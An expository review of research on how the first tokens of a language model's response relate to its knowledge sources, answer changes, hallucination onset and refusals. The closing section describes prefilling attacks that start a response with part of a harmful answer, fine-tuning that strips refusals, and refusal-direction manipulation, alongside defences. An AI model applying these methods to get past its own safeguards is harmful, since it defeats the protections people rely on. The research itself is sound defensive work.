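# Early tokens as evidence of which knowledge source a language model uses

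## How a model picks tokens and why its sources can disagree

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The network takes in all the text so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. These probabilities form the next-token distribution. A decoding rule picks one token from the distribution, the token is added to the text, and the network computes a new distribution for the next position. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this loop with the question of who wrote *The Origin of Species*. A good model gives "Charles" a high probability as the first token of the answer, and once "Charles" is in the text, "Darwin" becomes a likely next token.

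Each token the model picks becomes part of its input for the next one. Suppose somebody asks whether a lemon tree can live outdoors in Edinburgh, and the model gives "Yes" a probability of 55% and "No" 45% as the first word. The likely continuations after "Yes" concern sheltered walls and winter fleece, while those after "No" concern frost. The two responses give opposite advice even though their first words were almost equally probable. The model can still reverse course by writing "Yes, but it will probably die in the first winter", but this is less probable than a continuation that fits the opening, and ordinary decoding has no step that deletes the "Yes".

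### Scores, probabilities and decoding

The network's raw output is a score for each token, called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Jurafsky and Martin give an example with a vocabulary of four words that might follow "So long and thanks for". Scores of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of about 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

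Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, here "all", so the same model with the same prompt produces the same text every time, which is convenient in an experiment. Random sampling picks each token with its predicted probability, so it would pick "the" about a third of the time. Most chat systems use sampling, often with a temperature setting that divides the scores by a constant before the softmax. A constant below 1 widens the gaps between the scores and brings sampling closer to greedy decoding.

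A greedy response does not show whether the winning token had a probability of 44% or 99%. Two measures recover that information. One is entropy, which describes how spread out the whole distribution is. It is the sum of each probability multiplied by its logarithm, with the sign reversed. With logarithms to base 2, the lemon-tree distribution of 55% and 45% has an entropy of 0.99 bits, and a split of 99% and 1% has 0.08 bits. High entropy means that the probability is spread across different tokens, but not necessarily across different answers. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) points out that the probability may lie on several ways of writing one answer, such as "Saint" and "St" at the start of the same cathedral's name.

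Log-odds compare two candidates by taking the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. This equals the difference between their raw scores, because the sum in the softmax cancels out. For "all" against "the", the log-odds are 1.2 − 0.9 = 0.3. Zero means a tie, and the sign shows which candidate is ahead. Because log-odds leave out the rest of the vocabulary, two tokens with probabilities of 0.0044 and 0.0033 would also give about 0.3, even though the model would almost never write either.

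### Two sources of knowledge

A model can answer a factual question using parametric knowledge (memory for short), which it learned in training and stores in its weights. It can also use contextual knowledge (context for short), which is information supplied in the prompt, such as a document that a search system has fetched. Textbooks also use "context" for all the text before the next token, including what the model has just written, but here it means only the supplied information.

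A model's memory is harder to identify than its context because researchers seldom have access to the full training data, so they cannot look up what the model learned. As a working definition, *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2024) treats parametric knowledge as whatever the model generates when the question comes without a contradicting passage. By this definition, parametric knowledge can be false. If a model completes "Norway's capital city is" with "Bergen", "Bergen" is its parametric answer.

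The two sources can disagree for ordinary reasons. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2024) lists three: facts change after training ends, users apply general models to specialised subjects, and training data contain untrustworthy text. The supplied document can also be wrong.

A context-memory conflict is a disagreement between the prompt and the model's weights. Following an earlier survey, *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes it from inter-context and intra-memory conflict. In an inter-context conflict, two supplied documents disagree, and a model could follow either one while still relying on the prompt. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) divides such cases into six types: misinformation, inferential, temporal, granularity, perspective and ambiguity.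 Some of these are not flat contradictions, since two documents can differ because they date from different years or describe a place at different levels of detail.

*Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) describes an intra-memory conflict, which lies within the model's weights, as a model giving different responses to similar inputs, mainly because its training data contained conflicting information. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, separates static facts, which have one possible answer, from temporal facts, which change over time, and disputable facts, which depend on a viewpoint. For a temporal or disputable fact, the training data may contain several answers. The model's parametric answer is then only the one that a particular wording elicited, and a test that records it once may misclassify an effect of wording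 as a change of source.

### The conflict test

The standard way to study a context-memory conflict is to ask a model the same question twice. The researcher first asks, without any passage, who wrote *The Origin of Species* and records the answer, say "Darwin". The researcher then asks again with a passage that gives a different answer, such as a sentence crediting the book to Alfred Russel Wallace. The researcher classifies the second answer as context if it is "Wallace", memory if it is "Darwin", and other if it is anything else.

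Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, gave the test its influential early form, with one difference. They began with a passage that contained the correct answer and replaced every mention of it. In their example a text says that the United States declared war on Germany in 1917, the edited version says Taiwan, and the question is whom the United States fought in the First World War. They kept only the questions that a model had answered correctly with the original passage. They then counted how often it gave the original answer, the substitute or something else after the edit. Their memorization ratio is

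original answers ÷ (original answers + substitute answers).

The ratio leaves out answers other than the original and the substitute, so readers also need the raw counts. For example, the ratio is 0.25 if a model gives the original answer on 20% of the edited passages and the substitute on 60%, and it is also 0.25 if those shares are 2% and 6%. Other answers make up 20% of the total in the first case and 92% in the second.

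The choice of substitute affects what the test can establish. Wallace was a co-discoverer of natural selection, and a model may associate him with the book before it sees any passage. Tighidet and colleagues guard against this by choosing among the alternatives that the model ranks as least probable, which produces odd passages with sentences like "Elvis Presley is a citizen of Japan". Kortukov and colleagues instead use real documents. They collect the model's answers without a passage, discard the correct ones, and use a separate language-inference model to discard any that do not contradict the document. For the remaining questions, they sort the answers the model gives with the document into correct updates, incorrect updates and retained parametric answers. One question asks which disease Nikola Tesla contracted in 1873, for which the model answers malaria without the document and the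 document gives cholera.

In the design of Longpre and colleagues, a false passage contradicts a correct answer that the model can already give, so the model makes an error if it follows the passage. In the design of Kortukov and colleagues, the passage is true and the model's memory is mistaken, so following the passage is a correction. Real documents may mention the parametric answer as well as the correct one, so a model that writes the parametric answer could have copied it from the document.

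### What "the model used the context" can mean

Tighidet and colleagues state the usual reading of such a test: "If the model answers according to the prompt, then it uses context knowledge." They apply this rule to the model's generated answer, which is limited to ten tokens. This report examines a narrower version: if the first answer token matches the context, the model used the context. This inference can be read as a claim about which answer the model wrote, which source caused that answer, or which source the model generally favours.

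The claim about the written answer needs the least evidence. It can be checked by comparing the response with the passage, without looking inside the model. Researchers on attribution, the practice of tracing a statement to its sources, call this kind of support corroborative. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) notes that such an attribution would stay the same if another model had produced the same output. The comparison should be based on meaning, because comparing only tokens would record a false conflict between "Simon Peter" and "Saint Peter", which name the same person but begin with different words.

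*ContextCite* (2024) defines contributive attribution as identifying the sources that cause a model to generate a statement, whether or not they support it. When a model misreads a document, the document is a contributive source, but there may be no corroborative source, meaning one that supports the statement. A document can also support a statement without causing it. *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) uses the question of France's capital as an example. A model can answer "Paris" when the document says so and also when the document is about Canada. When memory and document agree, a match with the document therefore doesn't show which one the model used.

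Conflict tests are designed to remove that overlap, and they give some evidence about cause. If only the passage changes, and under greedy decoding the answer moves from "Darwin" to "Wallace", then the passage made a difference. Longpre and colleagues control the comparison more tightly, because their two prompts differ only in the substituted name. Such a comparison still does not show how the difference came about. Suppose that without a passage the model gives "Darwin" a probability of 0.90 and "Wallace" 0.06, so that the log-odds favour "Darwin" by 2.7. A passage about Wallace's travels that never mentions who wrote the book might be enough to close that gap. The passage would have caused the answer, but the association between Wallace and the theory would still have come from memory. For a name that began with a probability of one in ten thousand, the passage would have to shift the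 log-odds by 9.1 to draw level with "Darwin". The weights contribute very differently in these two cases, but a researcher who sees only the winning token cannot tell how much came from each source.

Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, make a related objection to conflict tests. They argue that inferring the source from the answer confuses where the information came from with how the model resolved a contradiction. They instead make only one source available, either by deleting every mention of a name that the model can recall unaided or by leaving in view a name that it failed to recall in several trials. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) sets a higher standard for verified attribution, requiring source labels that the experiment enforces, interventions on the model's internal activations, and a check against human judgements of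 reliance on a source.

A single answer can't show how often a model favours context over memory, and that rate depends on the questions, passages and wordings used to measure it. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (Shih, Winnicki and Cao, 2026) holds a false claim fixed and varies only its presentation. One prompt states that the grass is definitely purple, and another reports an unverified rumour that it is. If a model writes "purple" after the confident version and "green" after the rumour, neither answer alone gives much reason to call it a context-follower or a memory-follower. A memorization ratio is better evidence because it averages over many questions, but it measures the model's tendency only on that set of passages. A model with a strong overall tendency towards context may still have answered any given question from memory.

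### Which token to look at

A researcher who refers to "the first answer token" might mean any of at least three positions in a response.

A pivotal token is one whose replacement by a plausible alternative would substantially change the outcome. The term comes from the *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), where a token is pivotal if the probability of a correct solution differs sharply before and after it. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, use the term "forking token" for a closely related idea. They consider only alternatives that the model might well have written, because an implausible token would change how almost any sentence continues. In one of their examples, a model that must name the British head of state first writes the current year, and its answer is Queen Elizabeth if it wrote "2021" and King Charles if it wrote "2024".

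The commitment step is the position where the model begins to write its answer and so selects a candidate. Yeom and colleagues place it at the first token when the model gives only a short answer, and later when it writes a full sentence. The distinguishing token is the first token where two candidate answers differ. It depends on the two answers and how the model's vocabulary divides them into tokens, not on the probabilities the model gives them. "Germany" and "Taiwan" differ at the first token, while "Adam Smith" and "Adam Levine", a pair that Yeom and colleagues mention, differ only at the surname.

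Suppose the false passage credits *The Origin of Species* to Charles Dickens, and the model responds "According to the passage, Charles Dickens wrote it." If each word and comma counts as one token, the commitment step is the sixth token, "Charles", which fits both Dickens and Darwin, so the log-odds between them at that position are zero. The distinguishing token is the seventh, "Dickens". The pivotal token may be the first. If the model could easily have opened with "The" and gone on to write "The author was Charles Darwin", then "According" largely determined which name followed, even though it is not part of the answer. A response may also have no pivotal token. When a model would write "Darwin" after nearly any plausible opening, there is still a commitment step and a distinguishing token, but replacing a single token changes little.

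An instruction to reply with only a surname can put all three positions at the first token, which is one reason experimenters like short answers. Even then, the first token may not distinguish the answers, because a word can be split into several tokens. Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in a 12-word German title, and a model that splits both "Darwin" and "Dickens" after the "D" would write the same first token for either name.

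## Entropy and resampling studies of the tokens that change a response

A researcher can find the commitment step and the distinguishing token by comparing a response with the candidate answers. Pivotal tokens are harder to find because they depend on what the model would have written after a different token. One method computes the entropy of the next-token probabilities at every position and flags the positions where entropy is high. This takes little extra computation, since the model has to compute the probabilities anyway. The other method, resampling, puts a plausible alternative token at one position, has the model finish the response many times, and compares the outcomes with those that follow the original token.

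Entropy and resampling can give different results. High entropy may reflect only different ways of writing one answer, such as "Saint" and "St". A token can also determine the answer despite having low entropy. For example, if a model gives "Yes" a probability of 90% and "No" 10%, the entropy is only 0.47 bits, but the advice that follows may nearly always match the opening.

### Forking-path analysis

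Bigelow and colleagues introduced their version of resampling in 2024 and applied it to GPT-3.5. They had the model answer a question once with greedy decoding to get a "base path". At each position on that path, they listed up to ten tokens with a probability of at least 5%. They added each listed token to the text before that position and sampled 30 continuations. A second model then extracted the final answer from each continuation.

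This gives an outcome distribution for every position, which is the probability of each final answer averaged over the possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.6 and leads to answer A 90% of the time, and "No" has a probability of 0.4 and leads to A 10% of the time, then the probability of A is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. Once the model has written "Yes", the probability of A rises to 0.9.

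One of their statistical tests, change-point detection, looks for such jumps along the base path. The other, survival analysis, estimates the chance that a sampled response reaches its end without picking any alternative token that would shift the outcome distribution by more than a set distance. Their main threshold was 0.6, which with two possible answers means moving about 42 percentage points of probability from one to the other. Even a 2% chance of such a token at each of 100 positions leaves only a 13% chance of avoiding them all.

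The team analysed 30 questions from each of seven tasks, at a cost of about a million tokens per question.

| Task | What the model has to do | Responses with a change point | Mean survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinFlip | Say whether a coin is still heads up | 0% | 0.20 |
| LastLetter | Join the last letters of four names | 63% | 0.30 |
| AQuA | Solve multiple-choice maths word problems | 30% | 0.33 |
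| GSM8K | Solve maths word problems with open answers | 27% | 0.18 |
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 43% | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA | Answer questions that require several facts | 32% | 0.26 |
| StoryCloze | Write a story that ends in one of two given ways | 7% | 0.27 |

In six of the seven tasks, fewer than half of the responses had a detectable change point. The survival rates suggest far more instability, but the CoinFlip rate is a reason for caution. It implies that four in five sampled responses contained a token that changed the answer. If so, the outcome distribution should have been divided from the start, yet Bigelow and colleagues describe the model as certain of most CoinFlip answers at that point. Change-point detection can also mislead, because it tends to report false changes when the distribution hardly moves. The team countered this by tuning a noise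 setting by hand.

One HotpotQA question requires the model to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most probable outcome until token 34, where the model wrote "Mia", the start of "Mia Sara", an actress born on June 19, 1967. After that, nearly every continuation ended in the wrong answer. The model later made a second false statement, about a film, but this did not affect its answer. The model's confidence was about 40% at the first token and close to 100% at the end, so measuring it only at the end would have missed the earlier uncertainty.

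Other forks were less obviously connected to the content. In a physics question, the fork was a single digit. The model gave "9" a probability of 54% and "8" 29%, which led to accelerations of 9.8 and 8.9 m/s². In a GSM8K problem about electricity use, the most common answer was $3,528 if the model opened a parenthesis after "weekly consumption" and $504 if it wrote "by" instead. Both answers were wrong. The correct answer, 21, was the most probable outcome at the start but disappeared partway through.

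In HotpotQA, GSM8K and AQuA, most forks fell in the middle of the response rather than at the beginning. In LastLetter, AQuA and MMLU, many fell near the end, often where the model first stated its answer. Bigelow and colleagues also found a slight positive correlation between a token's probability and the probability that it marked a change point, so forks were not simply improbable tokens that diverted the response.

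### Sampling noise and cheaper searches

With 30 continuations, the standard error is about 9 percentage points for an answer whose true share is 50%, so the measured share will move up and down along the response even when the true share stays the same. With 1,000 continuations, the standard error is 1.6 points. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the apparent movement was noise by sampling 200 continuations for each plausible token on 100 multiple-choice questions, and 1,000 on a few, using two models with 8 billion parameters. Most of the fluctuation disappeared, but sharp changes remained at a small number of forks.

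That weakens the 2024 paper's suggestion that the model's path to an answer is chaotic, though the newer study used different models. The typical response in *Forking Fast* has long stable stretches, and a few tokens account for most of the change in the likely answer. They are easy to miss. With 30 continuations per token, the error near forks more than doubled, from 0.067 to 0.159, when the researchers checked every 16th token instead of every fourth. They also built a statistical model that smooths the noisy estimates and needs much less sampling, but it did slightly worse than the raw data at the largest forks.

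The *Phi-4 Technical Report* describes a search that requires less computation. It estimates the chance of a correct answer at both ends of a stretch of text. If the estimates differ enough, it splits the stretch and repeats the process on each part until it reaches single tokens. The search can miss a fork if one token lowers the chance of success and a later one in the same stretch restores it. Since it tracks only correctness, it also cannot detect a switch between two wrong answers, such as $3,528 and $504. *Cliff Tokens* (2026) looks only for tokens that lower the chance of a correct answer. It samples at every position and requires a statistically significant drop, because a fixed cut-off would pick up noise.

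### High-entropy tokens in reasoning

Measuring entropy takes so much less compute than resampling that researchers can do it for millions of tokens. For *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-8B, an Alibaba model, work through problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and computed the entropy of more than a million tokens. The empirical finding is that entropy was distributed unevenly. Just over half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, so the model was practically certain of them. The paper is best known for its figure of 20% high-entropy tokens, which follows from the researchers' decision to set the threshold at the 80th percentile, 0.672.

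Words with high average entropy included "wait", "however", "thus", "because" and "suppose", which connect one part of an argument to the next. Word endings and pieces of mathematical expressions had the lowest average entropy. Wang and colleagues call the high-entropy group "forking tokens". They tested these tokens as a group by changing the sampling temperature, and did not resample each one to see whether the answer changed. Lowering the temperature for forking tokens reduced accuracy more than lowering it for the other tokens, and raising it for the other tokens could produce nonsense.

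In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the tokens in successful attempts more probable. In their main experiment, Wang and colleagues compared training on all tokens with training on only the fifth that had the highest entropy. The 32-billion-parameter model averaged 66.6 on six mathematics benchmarks with all tokens and 70.7 with the high-entropy fifth. The gain was 3.0 points for the 14-billion model and 0.5 for the 8-billion model, which did slightly worse on one benchmark. The smallest model did much worse when trained on only the other 80% than when trained on all tokens.

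So most of the useful training signal lay in the high-entropy tokens. This is partly expected, because a token that already has a probability of 99.9% has little room to rise. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a later set of training experiments, measured 2,048 tokens from mathematics problems and found a rank correlation of 0.95 between a token's entropy and how much reinforcement learning changed it. Neither result shows that replacing a particular "however" would change the answer. The training experiment averages over huge numbers of tokens, and a group can contain most of the pivotal tokens along with many that make no difference.

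The result also depends on the task. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* reports that the advantage carried over from mathematics to programming problems, but *Entropy Is Not Enough* (2026) found that selecting tokens the same way did worse than ordinary training on visual reasoning. The evidence is mixed even for written reasoning. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews one study in which deleting low-entropy steps left accuracy unchanged while deleting high-entropy steps reduced it sharply, and another in which discarding high-entropy tokens could improve accuracy. The paper finds no consensus on whether such tokens mark real branching points in the reasoning or only uncertainty. *TIDE* (Zhang, Min and colleagues, 2026) combined entropy with a measure of how far a model's probabilities had moved from those of a reference model,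 and neither signal alone gave the full improvement in training.

### Choosing where to branch

If entropy reliably identified pivotal tokens, it should also identify the best places to sample several continuations. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (Al-Khalili, Hakim and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea. Its method writes up to 2,048 tokens greedily, selects one position, samples 32 continuations from there and takes a majority vote. The usual method samples all 32 from the beginning. On the 2024 AIME problems, Qwen3-8B scored 81.8% with the later fork and 80.1% with the usual method, and the later fork used 30% fewer tokens. Across models and benchmarks, the two methods scored about the same overall, with the later fork better in some cases and worse in others.

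Forks in the first two-fifths of the greedy text often did worse than later ones. This is weak evidence at best, because each question had one selected fork, so the early and late groups contained different questions. Al-Khalili and colleagues also report that 83% of the forks on the 2024 problems were in or directly after a key reasoning step.

Their test of the selection rule is more informative. On the same problems, a distilled DeepSeek model scored 86.0% whether it branched at the position their confidence measure picked, at the opposite extreme of that measure, at the position with the highest entropy, or at the very beginning. A version of the measure that used only the most probable token scored 82.6%, a gap of about one problem in 30. The position therefore made some difference in that case, but no rule for choosing it beat branching at the very beginning.

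The measure also has a problem. The printed formula averages the log-probabilities of the ten most probable tokens and selects the position with the lowest average, which the paper describes as the point of least confidence. But the average is low when one token has nearly all the probability, because the other nine are improbable. If one token has 99% and the other nine share 1%, the average is about −6.1, compared with −2.3 if all ten are equally likely. So unless the code reverses the sign, the method branches where the model is nearly certain. That would explain why its most common forking tokens were symbols such as "=", "−" and "(x", since Wang and colleagues found pieces of mathematical expressions among the tokens with the lowest entropy.

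### The first token of a hallucination

Entropy is more clearly useful for detecting where a false or unsupported statement begins. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (Snel and Oh, 2025) used RAGTruth, a collection of model responses with hallucinated passages marked by annotators. Snel and Oh recomputed the token probabilities for four open models, three from the Llama 2 family and one from Mistral. The median hallucinated passage was six to eight tokens long.

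For the first token of a passage, entropy gave an AUROC of nearly 0.8, meaning that a randomly chosen first hallucinated token had higher entropy than a randomly chosen non-hallucinated token almost 80% of the time. For later tokens in the same passage, every signal tested was only slightly better than chance. "Mia Sara" illustrates why. Several names may be plausible before "Mia", but after it "Sara" is nearly certain, so the probabilities don't show that the whole name is wrong.

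First-token detectability varied widely around the average when Snel and Oh computed the score separately for each response, so a threshold that works on one response may fail on another. The annotations also involve judgement. The entropy of the first token does not show that the token caused the rest of the passage. Testing that requires an intervention, such as supplying the correct first token and letting the model continue.

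The study offers limited evidence about which knowledge source a model uses. RAGTruth separates statements that conflict with the source material from those that add baseless information, but Snel and Oh pooled the two. A high-entropy first token could therefore mean that the document and the model's memory conflicted, or that neither contained the needed information.

### Forced openings in mathematics problems

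Kim and No (2026), in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, tested whether the first token, which precedes the rest of the response, is the most likely to be pivotal. For each problem, they ranked the possible first tokens by probability, forced the model to start with one of the top 20 and let it complete the solution normally. These tokens are typically words such as "First", "Let" or "To".

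The most extreme case was the instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma 4 31B. On GSM8K, it gave the most likely opening token an average probability of 0.995 and the twentieth most likely about 3 in 10 million. It solved 96.66% of the problems when forced to begin with the most likely token and 96.63% when forced to begin with the twentieth.

The opening token made no difference to the answer for nearly all the problems. Equal averages could hide changes that cancel out, with some problems going from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. But the model failed on only about 3.3% of attempts under each opening, so correctness can have differed on at most 6.7% of them.

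Before instruction tuning, the base version of the same model had less concentrated probabilities, and its accuracy fell further, from 70.01% with the first choice to 55.30% with the twentieth. The comparison doesn't show which part of later training removed this sensitivity. Across nine other combinations of model and dataset, including the instruction-tuned Gemma, accuracy never fell by more than 6.3 points, even though the first choice was between a thousand and ten million times as probable as the twentieth.

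The choice of first token changed how the model reached its answer much more than it changed the answer itself. Kim and No removed the first token from each solution and measured how much the remaining text differed in meaning. Solutions that began with the twentieth choice varied more than those from ordinary sampling. Whether a token counts as pivotal therefore depends on which outcome a researcher measures.

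When Kim and No trained a small Qwen model by varying the opening token across its practice attempts, it reached 86.3% accuracy on GSM8K, compared with 84.5% for standard training. Varying the highest-entropy token among the first 64 gave 85.4%. The differences are small, but they suggest that the best place to explore is not necessarily where the model is most uncertain.

An opening can still matter on a particular problem. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) describes a problem on which a small Llama model began its solution with "The" and left out a 24-week duration. After the researchers weakened the model's preference for common words, it began with "Each", included the duration and reached the correct answer. However, their change applied to the whole solution, so the first word may not fully explain the improvement.

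A token's position, its probability and its effect on the answer are thus separate properties. Gemma's most common opening was early and almost certain, but replacing it hardly ever changed the answer. "Mia" came 34 tokens into a response and reversed it. The "9" in the physics question was the model's most probable choice, and the answer depended on it. A first-token probability of 99% shows that the model would rarely have begun differently, but testing whether the answer depended on that opening requires forcing another one.

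## Refusals and the first few tokens of a response

Forcing a different first token hardly ever changed the answer in Kim and No's mathematics problems, but when a chat model declines a harmful request, it usually does so in its first few words, and those words largely determine what follows. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with aligned models, which have been further trained to follow instructions and decline harmful requests. On a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions, the aligned 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model began 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Qi and colleagues argued that safety training had mainly changed these opening tokens and left later predictions much as they were, which they call shallow safety alignment.

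### Comparing aligned and base models token by token

To find where the two models differ, Qi and colleagues computed the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between their next-token distributions at each position. For every token in the vocabulary, it takes

P(aligned) × log(P(aligned) ÷ P(base))

and adds up the results. The total is zero when the two models give every token the same probability. Suppose only two first words are possible, one that begins a refusal and one that begins an answer. If the aligned model gives them 95% and 5%, and the base model gives them 20% and 80%, the divergence is about 1.34 with natural logarithms.

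To compare the two models on the same text, Qi and colleagues used harmful answers to the 330 instructions, which they obtained from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo without its safeguards. At each position, both models received the instruction and the preceding part of the harmful answer. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on, so after a harmful opening, the aligned model predicted the next token much as the base model did. Part of the decline may occur because text often becomes more predictable as it goes on, which leaves two models less room to differ.

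A second experiment set the first words of each response. Without a set opening, the base Llama 2 model gave harmful responses to 68.6% of the instructions, and the base Gemma model to 85.4%. When every response started with "I apologize", the rates fell to 14.4% and 14.1%. With "I apologize, but I cannot", they fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. Neither model had received any safety training. Both had presumably learned from ordinary text that a refusal tends to follow such words, and the longer opening makes any other continuation less likely.

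The effect also ran in the opposite direction. The aligned Llama 2 model almost never gave a harmful response when it wrote its own opening, but it did so 42.1% of the time when the response already started with five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% of the time with 40 tokens. The opening therefore determined whether the model gave a harmful response to many instructions, but not all.

### Two remedies

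The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. Training can therefore bring the probability of the whole answer close to zero by lowering only that of the first token. Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons why training does this. First, people who write example responses don't write refusals that start halfway through a harmful answer. Second, reinforcement learning scores the model's own responses, and once nearly all of these open with a refusal, there are few harmful continuations left to penalise.

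Their first remedy was to add the missing examples. They built 256 sets of a harmful instruction, a harmful answer and a refusal, and trained the aligned Llama 2 model to produce the refusal. The refusal came straight after the instruction half the time, and after the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer the other half. They also trained the model on ordinary instructions paired with its own earlier responses, which helped preserve its other behaviour. After this training, the model gave a harmful response in 2.8% of cases when started with five tokens of a harmful answer, down from 42.1%, and in 4.5% of cases when started with 40 tokens, down from 57.0%. Its score on a test of general helpfulness fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. Fine-tuning on harmful data could still undo its refusals.

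The second remedy protects the opening of the response without reducing the model's dependence on it. Fine-tuning normally pushes up the probability of every token in the new training examples. Qi and colleagues multiplied the push at each position by a weight that starts at 1 and shrinks as the token becomes more probable than it was in the original aligned model. They made the weight shrink fastest for tokens two to five, more slowly for the first token, and slowest for tokens after the fifth. When a token has become ten times as probable as before, the weight is about 0.02 at the second position and 0.89 at the sixth.

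Ordinary fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised the aligned Llama 2 model's rate of harmful responses from 1.5% to 88.9%. With the protected opening, the rate rose to only 4.6%. Protection usually reduced performance on harmless tasks only slightly. On writing database queries, a score for word overlap with reference answers was 98.5% with protection and 99.1% without it, though the gap in GSM8K accuracy was larger, at 37.4% and 41.7%. Strongly protecting five positions preserved most refusals, which is stronger evidence than the KL curve that the refusals depended on the early tokens.

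### Deeper refusal training since 2024

In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), Zhang, Estornell and colleagues tested a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 that had been trained on mid-response refusals. They started its response with 500 tokens of a harmful answer and looked for a refusal in the next 50 tokens. The model refused in 47% to 61% of cases across four benchmarks, compared with 0% to 1.3% for the standard version.

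The gain was also fragile. Fifty steps of fine-tuning on harmless instructions cut the refusal rate from 90% to 10% when the response already began with 100 tokens of a harmful answer. The evidence is mixed on whether deeper training increases over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Zhang and colleagues report that it did in Llama 2. In Gemma 2, the refusal rate on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, was 14.0% before the training and 12.8% after.

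Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, changed the order of training instead of adding mid-response refusals. They trained on pairs of safe and unsafe responses, starting with pairs the model already handled well and moving to harder ones. To measure how far into a response the effect reached, they compared the log-probability of each token in unsafe responses before and after safety training. Between positions 20 and 100, the average drop was 3.3 with standard training and 9.0 with their method. As a geometric average, unsafe tokens became about 27 times less probable with standard training and about 8,100 times less probable with the new method.

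The effect on behaviour was much smaller than those factors suggest. When the response began with part of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful responses fell from 41.6% to 29.1% for a Llama 3 model, from 60.0% to 23.5% for Qwen3 and from 34.2% to 15.3% for Yi 1.5. Making a particular unsafe text improbable does not ensure a refusal, because the probability can move to a different unsafe continuation.

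Other methods work on a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally for each token. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) identified one direction in these activations that largely controls refusal. Adding it made models refuse harmless instructions, such as a request to list three health benefits of yoga. In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models to refuse after a bad start. During this training they removed the refusal direction at randomly chosen layers and tokens, so that the models had to produce the refusal by other means. They report that successful attacks, including those that impose an opening, fell by about 95%.

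Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, trained several independent refusal directions so that suppressing one would leave the others working. Six types of attack then succeeded 1.6% of the time on average. All six changed the prompt, and none forced the response to open a certain way, so the result is only weak evidence about how much refusal depends on the first few tokens.

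In models that reason before they respond, the decision to refuse can come before the visible refusal. For *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) sampled five reasoning texts for each of 1,946 prompts and five final responses for each reasoning text. In all four models they studied, the outcome varied much less once the reasoning was fixed. They then examined prompts on which different reasoning texts led to different outcomes. In a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on the larger model's outputs), the first sentence of the reasoning often determined whether the model refused. In GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model trained to reason about safety rules, the outcome was determined more gradually. Reasoning can therefore shift the sensitivity to early tokens from the start of the response to the start of the reasoning.

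Training since 2024 has made refusals much less dependent on their first few tokens, and in some tests nearly independent of them. The improvement is smaller when the harmful text is longer than any in the training examples, and later fine-tuning can erase it.

### Harmfulness and refusal inside the model

If an imposed "I apologize" can turn an untrained model's harmful answer into a refusal, the words alone are poor evidence that the model has detected any harm. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for that information in the activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token before the response, which is part of the fixed formatting that chat systems add.

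Models usually refuse harmful requests, so the exceptions help show whether activations reflect harmfulness or refusal. At the end of the instruction, activations for harmful requests that the model accepted were close to those for harmful requests it refused. Just before the response, they were closer to those for harmless requests it accepted. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused shifted the opposite way, from near the accepted harmless requests to nearer the refused harmful ones. The activations were thus grouped by harmfulness at the end of the instruction and, just before the response, by whether the model would refuse.

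Zhao and colleagues derived a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction from these groups. The cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was about 0.1 in Llama 2, according to their conference slides. Adding either direction could make a model refuse a harmless request, so they needed a test that would distinguish them. They described a request, asked whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". The model answered "No" for a request about making a cake. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction did not change it.

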